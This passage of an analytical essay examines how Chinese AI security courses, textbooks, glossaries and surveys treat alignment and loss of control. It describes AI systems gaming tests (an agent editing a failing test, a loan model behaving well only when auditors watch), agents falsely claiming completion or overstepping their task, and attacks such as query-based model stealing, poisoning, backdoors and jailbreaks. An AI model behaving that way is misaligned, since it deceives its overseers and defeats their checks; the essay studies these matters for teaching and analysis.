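An attacker who doesn't know a model's weights can try to steal them. If the four-pixel model is an online service that returns its total, he can send a picture with only the first pixel lit and get back 2, then one with only the second lit and get back −3. After four such queries he has the whole model. Larger models take many more queries, and the attacker usually ends up with an imitation trained on the answers. Ji cites a 2016 study in which imitations of older kinds of classifier were almost 100 per cent accurate. The attacker can then design adversarial examples on his copy and try them on the original,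 though Ji warns that they don't always work there.

Before choosing a defence, engineers write down a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can access. The attacker who altered the four pixels knew every weight, which Ji calls a white-box attack. The thief could only send queries and read the answers, which is a black-box attack. These attacks call for different defences, because returning "stop" or "not stop" instead of the exact total would slow down the thief but do nothing against someone who already has the weights.

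### "Alignment" and "loss of control" in the slides

The word for alignment, 对齐, is on two of the 2024 slides. On one, it means matching the features of pictures and text so that a model can compare them. On the other, Ji describes the last stage of training a large language model, in which developers align the model with human preferences and values to make it safer, fairer and more lawful, but he does not discuss how this could fail.

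The 2026 slides add a third use. In one case, an attacker adds a string of characters to a command, which breaks the model's "safety alignment mechanism", and a robot follows an order to stab someone. Loss of control (失控) also appears once in these slides. An attacker uses electromagnetic interference to confuse the touch sensors of a robotic hand, the hand goes out of control and an antique vase breaks.

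Ji reports in his slides that four large models produced plans to destroy humanity after being jailbroken, and he presents the plans as unsafe content that the models should have withheld. In 2026 he also warns that a jailbroken robot might make "reactionary" remarks, so this lecture also briefly covers content security.

In every version, Ji comes close to discussing alignment when he explains reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He notes that it has its own anquan problems, but sets it aside because researchers have studied supervised learning more. Students therefore hear that some systems pursue rewards, but not what happens if someone rewards the wrong thing.

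A 2026 slide that Ji presents as an example of leaked trade secrets reproduces part of a humanoid robot's hidden instructions. The makers tell the robot to give absolute priority to executing commands correctly, and to act cute or joke its way out if it lacks an ability or doesn't know something. A lecturer on alignment could use the same slide to ask why a company would want its robot to hide its ignorance, and whether a 35-kilogram machine that can run at two metres per second should put obedience first.

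The lecture therefore uses the terms 对齐 (alignment) and 失控 (loss of control) without covering either concern, so counting those terms across syllabuses would be misleading.

### A bus that nobody attacked

Suppose a city trains an AI system to drive its buses and gives it one point for every stop it leaves on time. The system learns to close the doors on schedule, as the city intended. Because waiting for slower passengers might lose it a point and never earns one, it also learns to pull away while they are still walking towards the bus, and one morning an old man falls while running for the doors.

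The bus has all the properties that Ji teaches. Nobody has read its software without permission or altered it, and it is in service all day. An engineer writing a threat model would have no attacker to include, because nobody, including the city, wants the old man to fall.

Ji describes data poisoning as something an attacker does, but he also accepts examples that somebody mislabelled unintentionally, so his definition leaves some room for a city that poisons its own training data by accident. This city's error, however, is in what it chose to reward, and checking the records won't reveal it. A careful person can see the mistake in a picture of an 8 labelled "6", but the bus's records contain no such mistakes, because the bus did leave on time whenever it got a point.

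### Which defences carry over

| Defence | Against an attacker | On the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Removes planted examples | Finds nothing to remove |
| Limiting queries and hiding scores | Makes the model harder to copy | Does nothing |
| Training on attacked pictures | Makes the model harder to fool | Makes the bus punctual in fog |
| Searching for failures before release | Finds inputs that fool the model | Helps if testers watch the passengers |
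| Restricting what the system can do | Limits what a hijacker can do | Helps if the bus can't move while someone is near the doors |
| An emergency stop | Ends an attack | Helps once somebody notices |

Some of the defences have drawbacks even when there is no attack. Ji points out that removing unusual examples from the training data makes a model less accurate if no attacker put them there.

Training on attacked pictures shows most clearly what is different about the bus. For each picture, developers combine the error on the clean version with the error on the attacked one:

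*J*(combined) = *α* × *J*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) × *J*(*x′*)

If *α* is 0.5, the two errors count equally. The training works for the road sign because both pictures show a stop sign, so the right answer is known and *J* measures the right thing. For the bus, the equivalent of *J* is the number of late departures. Training the bus on smeared cameras and jammed sensors will make it leave slow passengers behind more consistently, because the training still aims to reduce late departures.

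Searching for failures carries over better. An attacker starts with the result he wants and works back to an input that produces it. The city's testers could do the same in a simulator, looking for situations in which the bus earns all its points but someone gets hurt. However, they would first have to think of the passengers, which the city failed to do when it chose the reward. Security testers have an easier job because the threat model defines what counts as failure.

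Work on backdoors may also help. A model with a backdoor passes its tests but misbehaves when a trigger is present. The hypothetical loan model, which read applications properly only on days when auditors were checking, behaves in much the same way, with the auditors' absence as its trigger. Tools for finding backdoors might detect such a model, but many of them are designed to detect something small that an attacker has planted, such as a dot or a sticker, and the loan model has no trigger of that kind.

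Engineers can write a threat model without an outside attacker by treating the AI system itself as the attacker. In a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, Gao Wen and his co-authors propose assessing such systems by their capability, motivation and behaviour, much as an engineer would assess a hacker. They trace the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people can't control. Their remedies include strict limits on a system's basic values, selecting its motives and giving it human values, none of which a firewall requires. This kind of threat model suits a machine that makes its own plans, but it doesn't help with systems that have no motives.

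### What Fang Binxing includes

Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, edited a 2020 textbook called 人工智能安全. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (Fang, 2025) is probably an English edition of it, since a Chinese publisher, the Publishing House of Electronics Industry, holds the copyright. The English title uses both "security" and "safety" for the single Chinese word *anquan* (安全).

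Fang divides the field into "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety". AI for security means using AI as a defence, as Google does against spam. AI security concerns weaknesses in AI systems themselves. *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a chapter Fang co-wrote, sorts these weaknesses by whether they are in the data, the software framework, the algorithm, the model or its operation. Ji sorts by attack, so his scheme requires an attacker. Sorting by location leaves more room for accidents, because a weak part can also fail by itself, although *AI Security* calls all of these problems "security".

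The remaining part, AI safety, would cover machines that escape control. Fang analyses "artificial intelligence actants", presumably AI systems that act in the world, proposes a safety "hoop" for them and suggests ways to assess them. The word "hoop" suggests restraining the machine itself rather than its enemies. Many Chinese readers will think of the golden band in the novel *Journey to the West*, which tightens around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves.

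This suggests that Fang had disobedient machines in mind. But the publisher's description of the book refers only to the actants' "possible security problems" and does not mention loss of control. A hoop could also restrain a robot that a hacker has taken over, like the ones in Ji's 2026 slides. In the book's chapter *The Future of AI Security*, Gu and Fang (2025) ask how to "prevent and control AI safety threats", which could also refer to either kind of problem. Fang's anquan probably includes systems that escape control, but these descriptions do not prove it.

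### "Safety" in the title, attacks in the subtitle

*Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety: Risks, Attacks and Defenses* (Jiang, Ma and Wu, 2025) is a Fudan University textbook. The publisher describes it as an overview of AI's "security concerns" and ways to safeguard data and models. According to an earlier description, it would include a brief history of "AI security" and an introduction to its fundamentals.

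Here the data and the model need protection, and the subtitle shows that attackers are a large part of the danger. The "risks" could include accidents, but most of the book is probably about what English-speaking engineers call security. It probably says little about how an AI system might resist correction. The title of Gao's paper has the opposite mismatch, since it uses "security risks" for safety problems. The choice between "safety" and "security" in the English title of Chinese work on AI is therefore a poor guide to the content.

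Another book called 人工智能安全 cites both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents, and papers on adversarial attacks. This doesn't show how much the book says about such accidents, but the paper was evidently considered relevant to AI anquan.

### Has the Academy's category widened?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a framework for AI anquan (人工智能安全框架) in 2020 and a report on governing AI anquan in January 2026. If the Academy now included dangers from AI systems themselves in anquan, lecturers would have an authoritative reason to do the same.

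The foreword to the 2026 report gives reasons to look beyond ordinary cybersecurity. It argues that AI risks arise in more complex and varied places than network or data security risks, that defences are still experimental and tests harder to run, and that older management methods don't fit. It calls for a "dynamic" view of AI anquan and a plan of action for the whole industry, but it also lists a 2022 edition of the framework among the work it builds on.

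In the foreword to its 2024 report, the Academy had already described thinking about AI risk as becoming more global, forward-looking and systematic. That report's title refers to governing "risk" (风险), a word that doesn't imply an attacker, and its practical scheme is to identify, assess and respond to risks. The city could have used that scheme for its buses, but one that started with an attacker wouldn't have helped it.

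These are signs of a broader approach, but weak evidence that the category has widened. The Academy's earlier white paper, which DigiChina translated, already covered unexplainable algorithms and mass unemployment, neither of which requires an attacker. The places that the 2026 foreword describes as "more complex and varied" could include systems that resist correction, or just more software and data for hackers to attack.

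## Alignment and loss of control in Chinese teaching

Chinese lecturers do not need the word anquan to discuss AI systems that go wrong when no attacker is involved. The usual terms are 对齐 (alignment), 价值对齐 (value alignment) and 失控 (loss of control). Translators do not have to choose between safety and security for these terms, but 价值对齐 does not specify whose values an AI system should share, and 失控 does not specify who has lost control of what.

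### Whose values?

Engineers can define alignment without mentioning values. *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), a short-course syllabus from the Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA), describes the alignment problem as "mismatches between learned behaviour and human intent". By this definition, the homework tutor that gives pupils the answers is misaligned. Anyone who knows what its makers wanted can check this, whatever their views on education.

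Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI · 人工智能导论* (2026) is an introductory textbook for students and staff in every department. It defines 对齐 (alignment) as a process in which developers ask people to rank several answers to the same question and use the rankings to make the model more helpful, honest and harmless. According to the book, these aims conflict with each other, and the most disputed question is who defines the preferences.

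A small calculation shows why that question matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a key method behind ChatGPT, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people will rank answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a student asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Answer A advises reporting him, and answer B advises talking to him first. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, a standard reward model learns scores *r* that satisfy

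1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))) = 0.70

The difference between the scores is then ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30), or about 0.85, and training pushes the chatbot towards A. If the company had hired a different group of raters and only 40 in 100 had preferred A, the difference would have been ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60), or about −0.41, and the same training would have pushed the chatbot towards B. The formula doesn't show which group was right. The reward model also gives each answer a single score for everyone, so training goes against the preference of the 30 people in the first group who chose B.

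Officials use 价值对齐 more loosely. Version 2.0 of TC260's Framework places it between technical safeguards and collaborative governance, as one layer of the basic principles for trustworthy AI. These principles are meant to prevent the loss of human control over AI. The passage does not name any values or a procedure for finding them, but it does mention threats to human survival, and few people would object to an AI that valued human survival.

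The Ministry of Education's April 2026 plan is harder to interpret because it calls for value alignment in models built for schools, where the values could easily be the ones pupils are supposed to learn. A developer might reasonably use the same preference training that teaches chatbots to refuse political questions. A tutor trained this way could express every approved value and still give pupils the answers to their homework. That tutor would be misaligned in BIMSA's sense, even though it would be aligned under one plausible reading of the ministry's plan.

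### The Tsinghua glossary

Chinese literature has no established definition of 失控 (loss of control) in the context of AI, according to Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law. He says this at the start of his bilingual entry on the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published in December 2025.

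According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), experts from the centre and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, met in Munich in February 2025 and proposed 20 terms related to AI risk. Each side then supplied its own definitions for nine of them. The glossary is meant to help China and the United States understand each other, not to teach undergraduates.

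Li's claim is consistent with TC260's 2024 warning about 失控, which described how a system might escape but did not define the term. Li built his own definition from the everyday meaning of "control", citing a dictionary and a book on military command technology. Chinese computer scientists may well have working definitions that he overlooked or did not regard as established. Still, if a specialist working group found no definition it could simply adopt, a lecturer preparing a general class would probably not have found much either.

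Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if "humans are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation". The second condition is close to what English-speaking researchers mean by loss of control. The first is close to misalignment, so a misaligned system counts as out of control even if its operators could switch it off immediately.

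The bus that pulls away from slow passengers meets the first part of the definition but not the second, because the city can take it off the road once somebody complains. A trading program that makes exactly the trades its owners want, but too fast for anyone to intervene, meets only the second. The loan model that behaves well on audit days meets both. Nearly everything that worries people about advanced AI also meets both, which supports the definition. Its weakness is that a station gate with a broken face-recognition system meets the first part too, and nobody would call that loss of control.

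Below the definition, Li quotes a narrower one from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. An agent shows "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) if it leaves its intended path and causes unpredictable physical consequences. One possible cause is 目标函数失配, which the English version translates as "objective-function misalignment". 失配 means "mismatch" and is not a form of 对齐, so a search for 对齐 would miss this passage even though it plainly concerns alignment. Because the narrower definition requires physical consequences, it would exclude the loan model, which only sends letters.

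Li also borrows two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of particular acts only if it gave direct orders for them. Li suggests applying these tests to an AI system instead of an armed group. If a woman tells an agent to tidy her inbox and it deletes an important letter, she might have overall control, because she set it up and gave it the job, but not effective control, because she never ordered the deletion.

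These tests could help a court decide who is responsible for the lost letter. They would be less useful to the woman while the agent was still deleting things, because she would need to know whether she could prevent the next deletion. Under the first test, she could be responsible for an agent that nobody was able to stop.

The list of countermeasures, most of it taken from version 2.0 of the Framework, is also mixed. Regular testing by developers, monitoring and emergency response suit the problem that Li has defined. But the list also includes "safety guardrails" (安全护栏), which filter forbidden or unexpected material out of what a model reads and writes. The loan model's letters contain nothing that these filters would block.

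### When knowledge gets out

Another of Li's examples of 失控, also from version 2.0 of the Framework, is loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. He places it directly below the example of the agent that leaves its intended path, as if the two were the same kind of problem.

This misuse, which TC260 had relabelled in 2025, fits Li's own definition badly. If a chatbot tells a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, its developers can still retrain it or shut it down, so the second part of the definition does not apply. The first part applies only if "human-intended objectives" means the developers' objectives, since the developers presumably wanted the chatbot to refuse.

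The Chinese text makes it fairly clear that the knowledge escapes, not the AI system. It warns that the existing system of controls (现有管控体系), evidently the controls on weapons, would become ineffective. The English translation is less helpful, although the glossary was written to prevent misunderstandings. It makes the danger depend on acting "without insufficient management", which is the opposite of what the Chinese says.

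The two problems also need different remedies. To keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse and check who is using it. None of this would help with a system that pursued a goal of its own. People would need ways to notice what it was doing and stop it. The problems partly overlap, since a system that had escaped its operators could use knowledge of weapons itself, and a developer who can't get a model to refuse reliably doesn't fully control it.

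Even so, a lecturer could teach a class on 失控 (loss of control) that covers only terrorists and chemical weapons, cite official guidance throughout, and never mention systems that escape human control. The term 失控 would then obscure the concern it usually names, even without the word anquan.

### From alignment to contract

Some Chinese philosophers think alignment is the wrong goal for very advanced AI. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, 杨庆峰, and colleagues, 2026), a report on the ethics of superintelligence, for the World AI Conference in July. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in the most important kinds of thinking and acting.

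They use 失控 (loss of control) for a fairly ordinary problem, listing it beside misuse as something that goes wrong when people use AI as a tool. For superintelligence, they ask whether humanity can keep 总体控制 (overall control) and 价值主导 (the lead in deciding values). This is the loss of control that worries alignment researchers, under a different name. For general AI that falls short of superintelligence, they list 目标不一致 (inconsistent goals) as a risk, which describes misalignment without using the term 对齐 (alignment).

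In a table, Yang and colleagues sort ethical issues by whether they hinder innovation, fit in with it or encourage it. Value alignment (价值对齐) appears with privacy in the middle group, which covers issues that engineers can solve and that would not cause a social crisis if they arose. Confusingly, the description of the group that hinders innovation begins with the word 对齐化, roughly "turning into alignment", although this group covers dilemmas that nobody can remove by writing code, such as justice and social divides.

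It is hard to see why value alignment belongs with privacy if the danger is that humanity may lose the lead in deciding values. Yang and colleagues may be thinking of today's chatbots, whose developers can fix a bad answer with more training. Their definition of superintelligence fits this reading, because it includes first-person experience, self-awareness and knowledge of how to preserve itself. On this account, the serious problems begin with a new kind of being, yet the loan model has already learned to deceive its auditors without having any experiences.

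The report proposes moving from one-way 对齐, in which the machine adapts to people, to two-way 共契, roughly a "mutual compact". A contract between people and AI would monitor "ethical friction" and suspend any conflict it found. It would use a four-valued logic, which normally means that a statement can be true, false, both or neither. People would discuss the suspended cases and make the final decision. In a hospital, for example, an AI system might have one rule to tell patients the truth and another to spare them distress. The statement that it may read out a frightening test result would then be both true and false, and the system would wait for the doctors to decide.

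This is a sensible way to handle a conflict between rules, and it leaves the final decision to people. But it works only if the AI system stops when the contract suspends the case. If people can rely on that, they already have the control that the contract is supposed to secure. Otherwise, a superintelligent system could ignore the contract. Courts enforce contracts between people, and the hospital would need an equally strong way to enforce this one.

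Yang and colleagues are more persuasive about a loss of control that does not require any system to resist shutdown. They compare people who hand their judgement to machines with Faust, who sold his soul to the devil. In return for efficiency, accurate predictions and a false sense that they are not to blame, people give up the habit of thinking for themselves and taking responsibility. If the staff of a loan office had forgotten how to assess an application, they would be unable to oversee the office's model, even if it did not deceive them. This would meet the second part of Li's definition.

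### Four texts for students

Students are more likely to meet these ideas in a textbook than in a think-tank report. Gou Jin (缑锦) and Ying Hui's (应晖) *人工智能导论* (2025), from Tsinghua University Press, is an introduction to AI for first-year students by teachers at Huaqiao University. The same publisher offers *AI 进化史* ("The Evolution of AI"), the opening lecture of a popular introduction. With the Shanghai Jiao Tong University textbook and the BIMSA course, there are four texts. The sample is small, and it is not random because a university or publisher chose to put each text online.

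A concern counts as absorbed only if a text teaches it under the heading anquan, or "safety" in a course taught in English. One of the four texts teaches alignment under other headings, so it needs a label other than "absorbed".

| Text | Where and under what heading | Explanation | Length | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Alignment in chapter 9, "From text continuer to assistant"; agents that cheat or overstep in chapter 12, "How it fails" | Rankings by people shape a model, which may satisfy a test instead of its user | Three sentences in chapter 9's list of terms; about a page on failures in chapter 12 | Taught, but not as anquan |
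| Gou and Ying | No heading; the nearest is "Challenges brought by AI" in chapter 1 | None in the headings | About a page for all challenges | Absent from the contents list |
| *AI 进化史* | No heading; the nearest passage is about AI that sets its own goals | A step still needed for general AI | One line | Absent from the lecture |
| BIMSA | Lecture 5, "Alignment of LLMs", in a course on "safety" | Learned behaviour may not match human intent; methods and their limits | One lecture out of five | Alignment absorbed, in English |

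None of the four obscures the concern, because the only one with "safety" in its title also covers alignment.

### A textbook by Claude

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's book has the broadest coverage, but it is awkward evidence because Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote the text and drew the diagrams on 2 September 2026. Zhu Yanmin (朱燕民), the computer science professor who teaches the course, approved the result. According to the book, an AI agent built the accompanying website while humans set the direction, looked at screenshots and made choices.

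Zhu's approval shows that a Chinese professor was willing to teach this material under his own name, though he might have chosen different words. "More helpful, more honest, more harmless" is the usual English trio, which BIMSA's syllabus also has, and Claude could have taken it from English sources. The wording is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese authors write about alignment. Oddly, Claude was also explaining methods like the ones a company had used to train it. The book partly acknowledges this when it advises readers to notice where the text avoids a difficulty or sounds suspiciously confident.

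The book explains alignment itself well, presenting it as part of how a chatbot is made. A model first learns to continue text, then is trained on sample answers, and finally learns from people's preferences. A later eleven-page topic is described as practical work on training a model "from data to alignment" (从数据到对齐).

Chapter 10, on made-up answers, shows what can go wrong in the last stage. Before alignment training, a model's estimates of its own accuracy are often reliable, so answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about eight times in ten. Alignment training tends to make these estimates less reliable, because raters prefer answers that sound certain. Raters also tend to reward answers that accept the question's premise. If a user asks why the economy declined after the Ming dynasty moved its capital to Nanjing, the chatbot may explain the decline even though the move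 never happened. Both cases can help students understand misalignment, because developers wanted honesty but the model learned the slightly different behaviour that raters rewarded.

Chapters 11 and 12 are about agents. Chapter 11 explains that an agent's mistakes have consequences outside the conversation, such as a deleted folder or a real payment, and recommends that agents take reversible actions on their own and ask before irreversible ones. An illustration shows an agent at work with a person outside the loop who can stop it. The chapter ends by urging readers to shift control from output to action, which explains the distinction between a content filter and human control in words a first-year student could follow.

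Chapter 12 describes seven ways agents fail, three of which bear directly on alignment. An agent may say it has finished when it has not. It may do more than its user asked, such as rewriting five files instead of one. And if its task is to make a failing program pass a test, it may change the test. The book explains this last case as 奖励破解 (reward hacking), in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The book also includes a revision question about it.

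The book attributes all seven failures to the software around the model, its instructions and its permissions, rather than to the model not being clever enough, so people can reduce all of them by better design. This is useful advice for someone about to give an agent access to her email, but it is less convincing as a general account. For the altered test, the book recommends forbidding the agent to change tests and looking at the test files first. An agent still trying to pass could write a program that recognised the test questions and returned the expected answers. The rule blocks one trick without removing the reason for cheating, and a cleverer model would presumably find more tricks.

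These chapters mostly use the word anquan in other contexts. The book calls prompt injection the most important anquan problem of the age of agents, using the word in its cybersecurity sense. It also calls the rules that restrict an agent its seat belt (安全带). It applies neither use to the agent that changes its own test. In chapters 10 to 13, 失控 ("loss of control") appears only in 成本失控, "runaway costs", which happen when a simple task runs for hundreds of rounds and produces a shocking bill.

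The book's history chapter reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and that Yoshua Bengio now works mainly on AI safety (AI 安全). The chapter doesn't explain what they are afraid of, so a student might guess deepfakes rather than something worse.

### Two books from one publisher

Gou and Ying wrote for readers who want to use AI. In their preface, they describe people who hope to build applications quickly with "light" mental effort and to work faster. The eleven chapters cover computer hardware, programming, language models, images, speech and the Chinese chatbots Qwen and DeepSeek, and end with about 30 pages on an AI office suite.

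No chapter or section heading contains 安全, 对齐, 失控 or the word for ethics. "Challenges brought by AI" begins on page 26 and the next section on page 27, so any discussion of loss of control there must be brief. The social questions that AI painting raises get more space, about five pages.

The order of the chapters suggests how alignment came to be left out. Gou and Ying explain the transformer, the design behind modern language models, step by step until it can continue a sentence. The next chapter introduces chatbots and how to use them well. No heading covers the stage in between, when developers turn a model that continues sentences into one that answers questions. Alignment belongs in that stage. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University book has a chapter on it. Without such a chapter, a textbook has no obvious place to discuss whose preferences a chatbot learned.

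The book opens with the diary of an AI assistant that looks after a boy called Xiaoming. It wakes him, checks his homework, chooses his cartoons and plays soft music until he falls asleep. It then watches the world in silence and thinks about the future. The assistant has feelings and plans, and all of them suit Xiaoming perfectly. The diary is meant to be charming, but it presents alignment as a given, so a reader might not realise that somebody has to achieve it.

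*AI 进化史* also omits training on people's preferences, the stage that matters for alignment. The lecture describes how GPT was trained on vast amounts of labelled text, then unlabelled text, until abilities suddenly "emerged". The Shanghai Jiao Tong University book puts these stages in the opposite order, with the model trained first on vast quantities of text and then on selected examples.

The lecturer knows that these systems can mislead people. He explains that a language model has to give some response, whether or not it is true, and he calls this rather dangerous. When a user points out a mistake, the model apologises and compliments the user on noticing. He also quotes Alan Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often have no idea what is going on inside it. These are good starting points for a discussion of alignment, but he uses them to give advice on writing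 better prompts and checking answers.

He comes closest to discussing loss of control when he lists what AI still lacks before it can match people in every area, including the ability to set its own goals instead of responding passively to what people type. He treats this as a technical gap and moves on to personal assistants, automated research and a society in which people and machines live in partnership. He does not consider that a system might set itself a goal that people dislike. He expresses slight unease only on the last page, about machines so clever and so good with feelings that people may not be ready for them.

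An opening lecture has to hold its audience's interest, and 19 pages on the history of AI from Turing to ChatGPT can't cover everything. The omission would matter more if this were the course's only lecture on AI.

### A specialist course

Alexey Zaytsev taught BIMSA's course in April 2025, for graduate students and engineers who already knew machine learning. The syllabus begins with how language models work, then covers false answers and attacks, including the data poisoning that cybersecurity students also learn about. Misalignment appears in the second lecture, among the problems that can arise during training.

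The fifth lecture is entirely about alignment. It defines the problem, then covers training on selected examples, learning from human feedback, and "constitutional AI", in which a model learns from written rules instead of people's ratings. It then covers the limits of these methods and research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to check work that is too long or difficult for them to judge directly. This is the closest the syllabus comes to loss of control, since people who can no longer judge what a system does will struggle to correct it.

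Zaytsev's course is the clearest case of absorption among the four texts. It has "safety" in its title and gives one lecture to attacks and another to alignment. But Zaytsev taught in English, so the course doesn't show that a Chinese lecturer would put the same topics under anquan.

The course page also gives two different topics for the fifth lecture. The detailed syllabus lists "Alignment of LLMs", but the short list above it has state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. The timetable has room for five sessions of two hours and 25 minutes, the last on Friday 25 April, so there was probably time for only one of the two.

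## What Chinese students say about AI risk

Good teaching about alignment may not lead students to worry about it or connect it with the word anquan. The survey of Chinese students that comes closest to measuring this, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), is two and a half years old. Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China.

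### Tsinghua and Peking, April 2024

Corvino and Li ran the survey from 18 to 20 April 2024 on the "Treehole" (树洞) platforms, which only current students of each university can use. Respondents gave their WeChat IDs to receive a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). Each university supplied about half the sample, and about 60 per cent of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the true proportion. Students chose whether to take part, so the sample may lean towards those already interested in AI.

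| Question or statement | Yes or agree (%) | Neutral or uncertain (%) | No or disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 17.5 | 32.6 |
| Pause large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months | 35.2 | 21 | 43.3 |
| Worried about AI's effects on their own lives | 31.2 | 20.1 | 49.1 |
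| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US | 25.7 | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 19.0 | 63.7 |

These figures come from the body of the article. Its summary gives 31 per cent for regulation and 7 per cent for cooperation, apparently because it omits the digits before the decimal point.

Some answers are hard to interpret. Corvino and Li take the 60.7 per cent who disagreed that AI could be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States to mean that the two countries must work together. But a student who thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed. This question is the most likely to have contained anquan, since the usual Chinese for "safely" is 安全地. If it did, some students may have had military rivalry in mind, and others accidents.

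The last row comes from a question about how worried students were that "machines with AI" might one day endanger humanity. Corvino and Li adapted the question from the polling company YouGov and report the answers as agreement or disagreement. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, had already warned that people might answer a similar YouGov question according to how likely they thought the danger was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. A student who expected AI to destroy humanity in 300 years could truthfully say she was not worried.

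Corvino and Li conclude that these students are less worried about AI than Americans are. Several comparisons support this conclusion. In Rethink Priorities' poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023, an estimated 51 per cent supported a pause and 48 per cent expected more good than harm. But the Americans reported less worry about AI in daily life, with 72 per cent worrying little or not at all. The polls also took place a year apart. The American poll covered adults of all ages and the Chinese one covered students at two elite universities, so American students would make a better comparison.

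### Last in one ranking, second in another

Two of Corvino and Li's results seem to conflict. When students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the AI risks that concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy (26.6 per cent).

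The first question compares AI with other ways humanity could die out, while the second compares existential risk with misinformation, inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems. Most of these other problems would leave nearly everyone alive.

The first question is also about likelihood and the second about concern, which depends partly on how bad the outcome would be. For example, a student might think nuclear war has a 3 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and misaligned AI a 1 per cent chance. She might also be 90 per cent sure that somebody will use AI to spy on her, but consider extinction 1,000 times worse. If she counts the badness of surveillance as 1 and multiplies probability by badness, surveillance scores 0.9 and extinction by AI scores 10. She can therefore rank AI below nuclear war for likelihood and existential risk above surveillance for concern without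 contradicting herself.

"Existential risk" also covers more than misaligned AI. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a lethal virus, a student could count the attack as an existential risk from AI in one question and as a pandemic in the other.

When Corvino and Li added up the full rankings instead of counting only first choices, existential risk fell to third place, behind misinformation. This can happen when opinion is divided. Here is an invented class of 100 students ranking three risks, with two points for a first choice and one for a second:

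| Students | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Surveillance | Misinformation | Existential risk |
| 35 | Existential risk | Surveillance | Misinformation |
| 20 | Misinformation | Surveillance | Existential risk |

Existential risk comes second in first choices, with 35, but last in points, with 70, against 145 for surveillance and 85 for misinformation. This is because a substantial minority ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. The real students may have divided in a similar way. Seven risks shared the first choices, so the second-placed risk must have received at least 12 per cent of them. The 17.3 per cent of students who saw a possible threat to humanity could account for most of those votes.

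AI also came last among the causes of extinction in a US poll by Rethink Priorities, and the word anquan can hardly explain that result. An estimated 4 per cent of US adults chose AI as the most likely cause, against 42 per cent for nuclear war and 8 per cent for a pandemic. The Americans picked one cause, whereas the Chinese students ranked them all.

### Strong AI and a pause

Two older surveys found much more concern about loss of control. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report 1,032 valid responses from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They defined "strong AI" as AI that equals or surpasses people at everything. Of the respondents, 68.4 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk, but 77.1 per cent thought people should develop it.

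Zeng and Sun also asked people to describe the risks in their own words, and the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. This is the best evidence in any of these surveys that Chinese respondents will raise loss of control without choosing it from a list. But the question was about machines at least as clever as people, which strongly suggested that answer. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", which could include a robot vacuum cleaner, and that may explain much of the gap between 68 and 17 per cent.

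Zeng and Sun aimed their survey mainly at young and middle-aged people connected with AI, including students, but do not give separate results for students. They recruited partly by sharing the survey with friends on WeChat. About 90 per cent of respondents chose one of the dates offered for the arrival of strong AI, the last of which was "after 2120", and the most popular answer was 2050. Corvino and Li misread this figure, reporting that about 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120.

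The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) covers 566 people who responded by 4 April, within a week of an open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 33 per cent supported a pause of some kind, close to the figure for Corvino and Li's students a year later. Some 31 per cent opposed a pause, and 30 per cent thought it would not work. Supporters mentioned lack of control, misuse, unemployment and the enslavement of humanity. Some of these ideas may have come from the letter, which had warned of losing control of civilisation.

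In the same survey, 90.8 per cent of respondents wanted a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for large models used in social services. This result does not show whether they were worried about deepfakes, a machine takeover or something else. Neither this survey nor Zeng and Sun's separates students from other respondents, and both predate most of the chatbots that Chinese students now use.

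### Wrong answers and lazy habits

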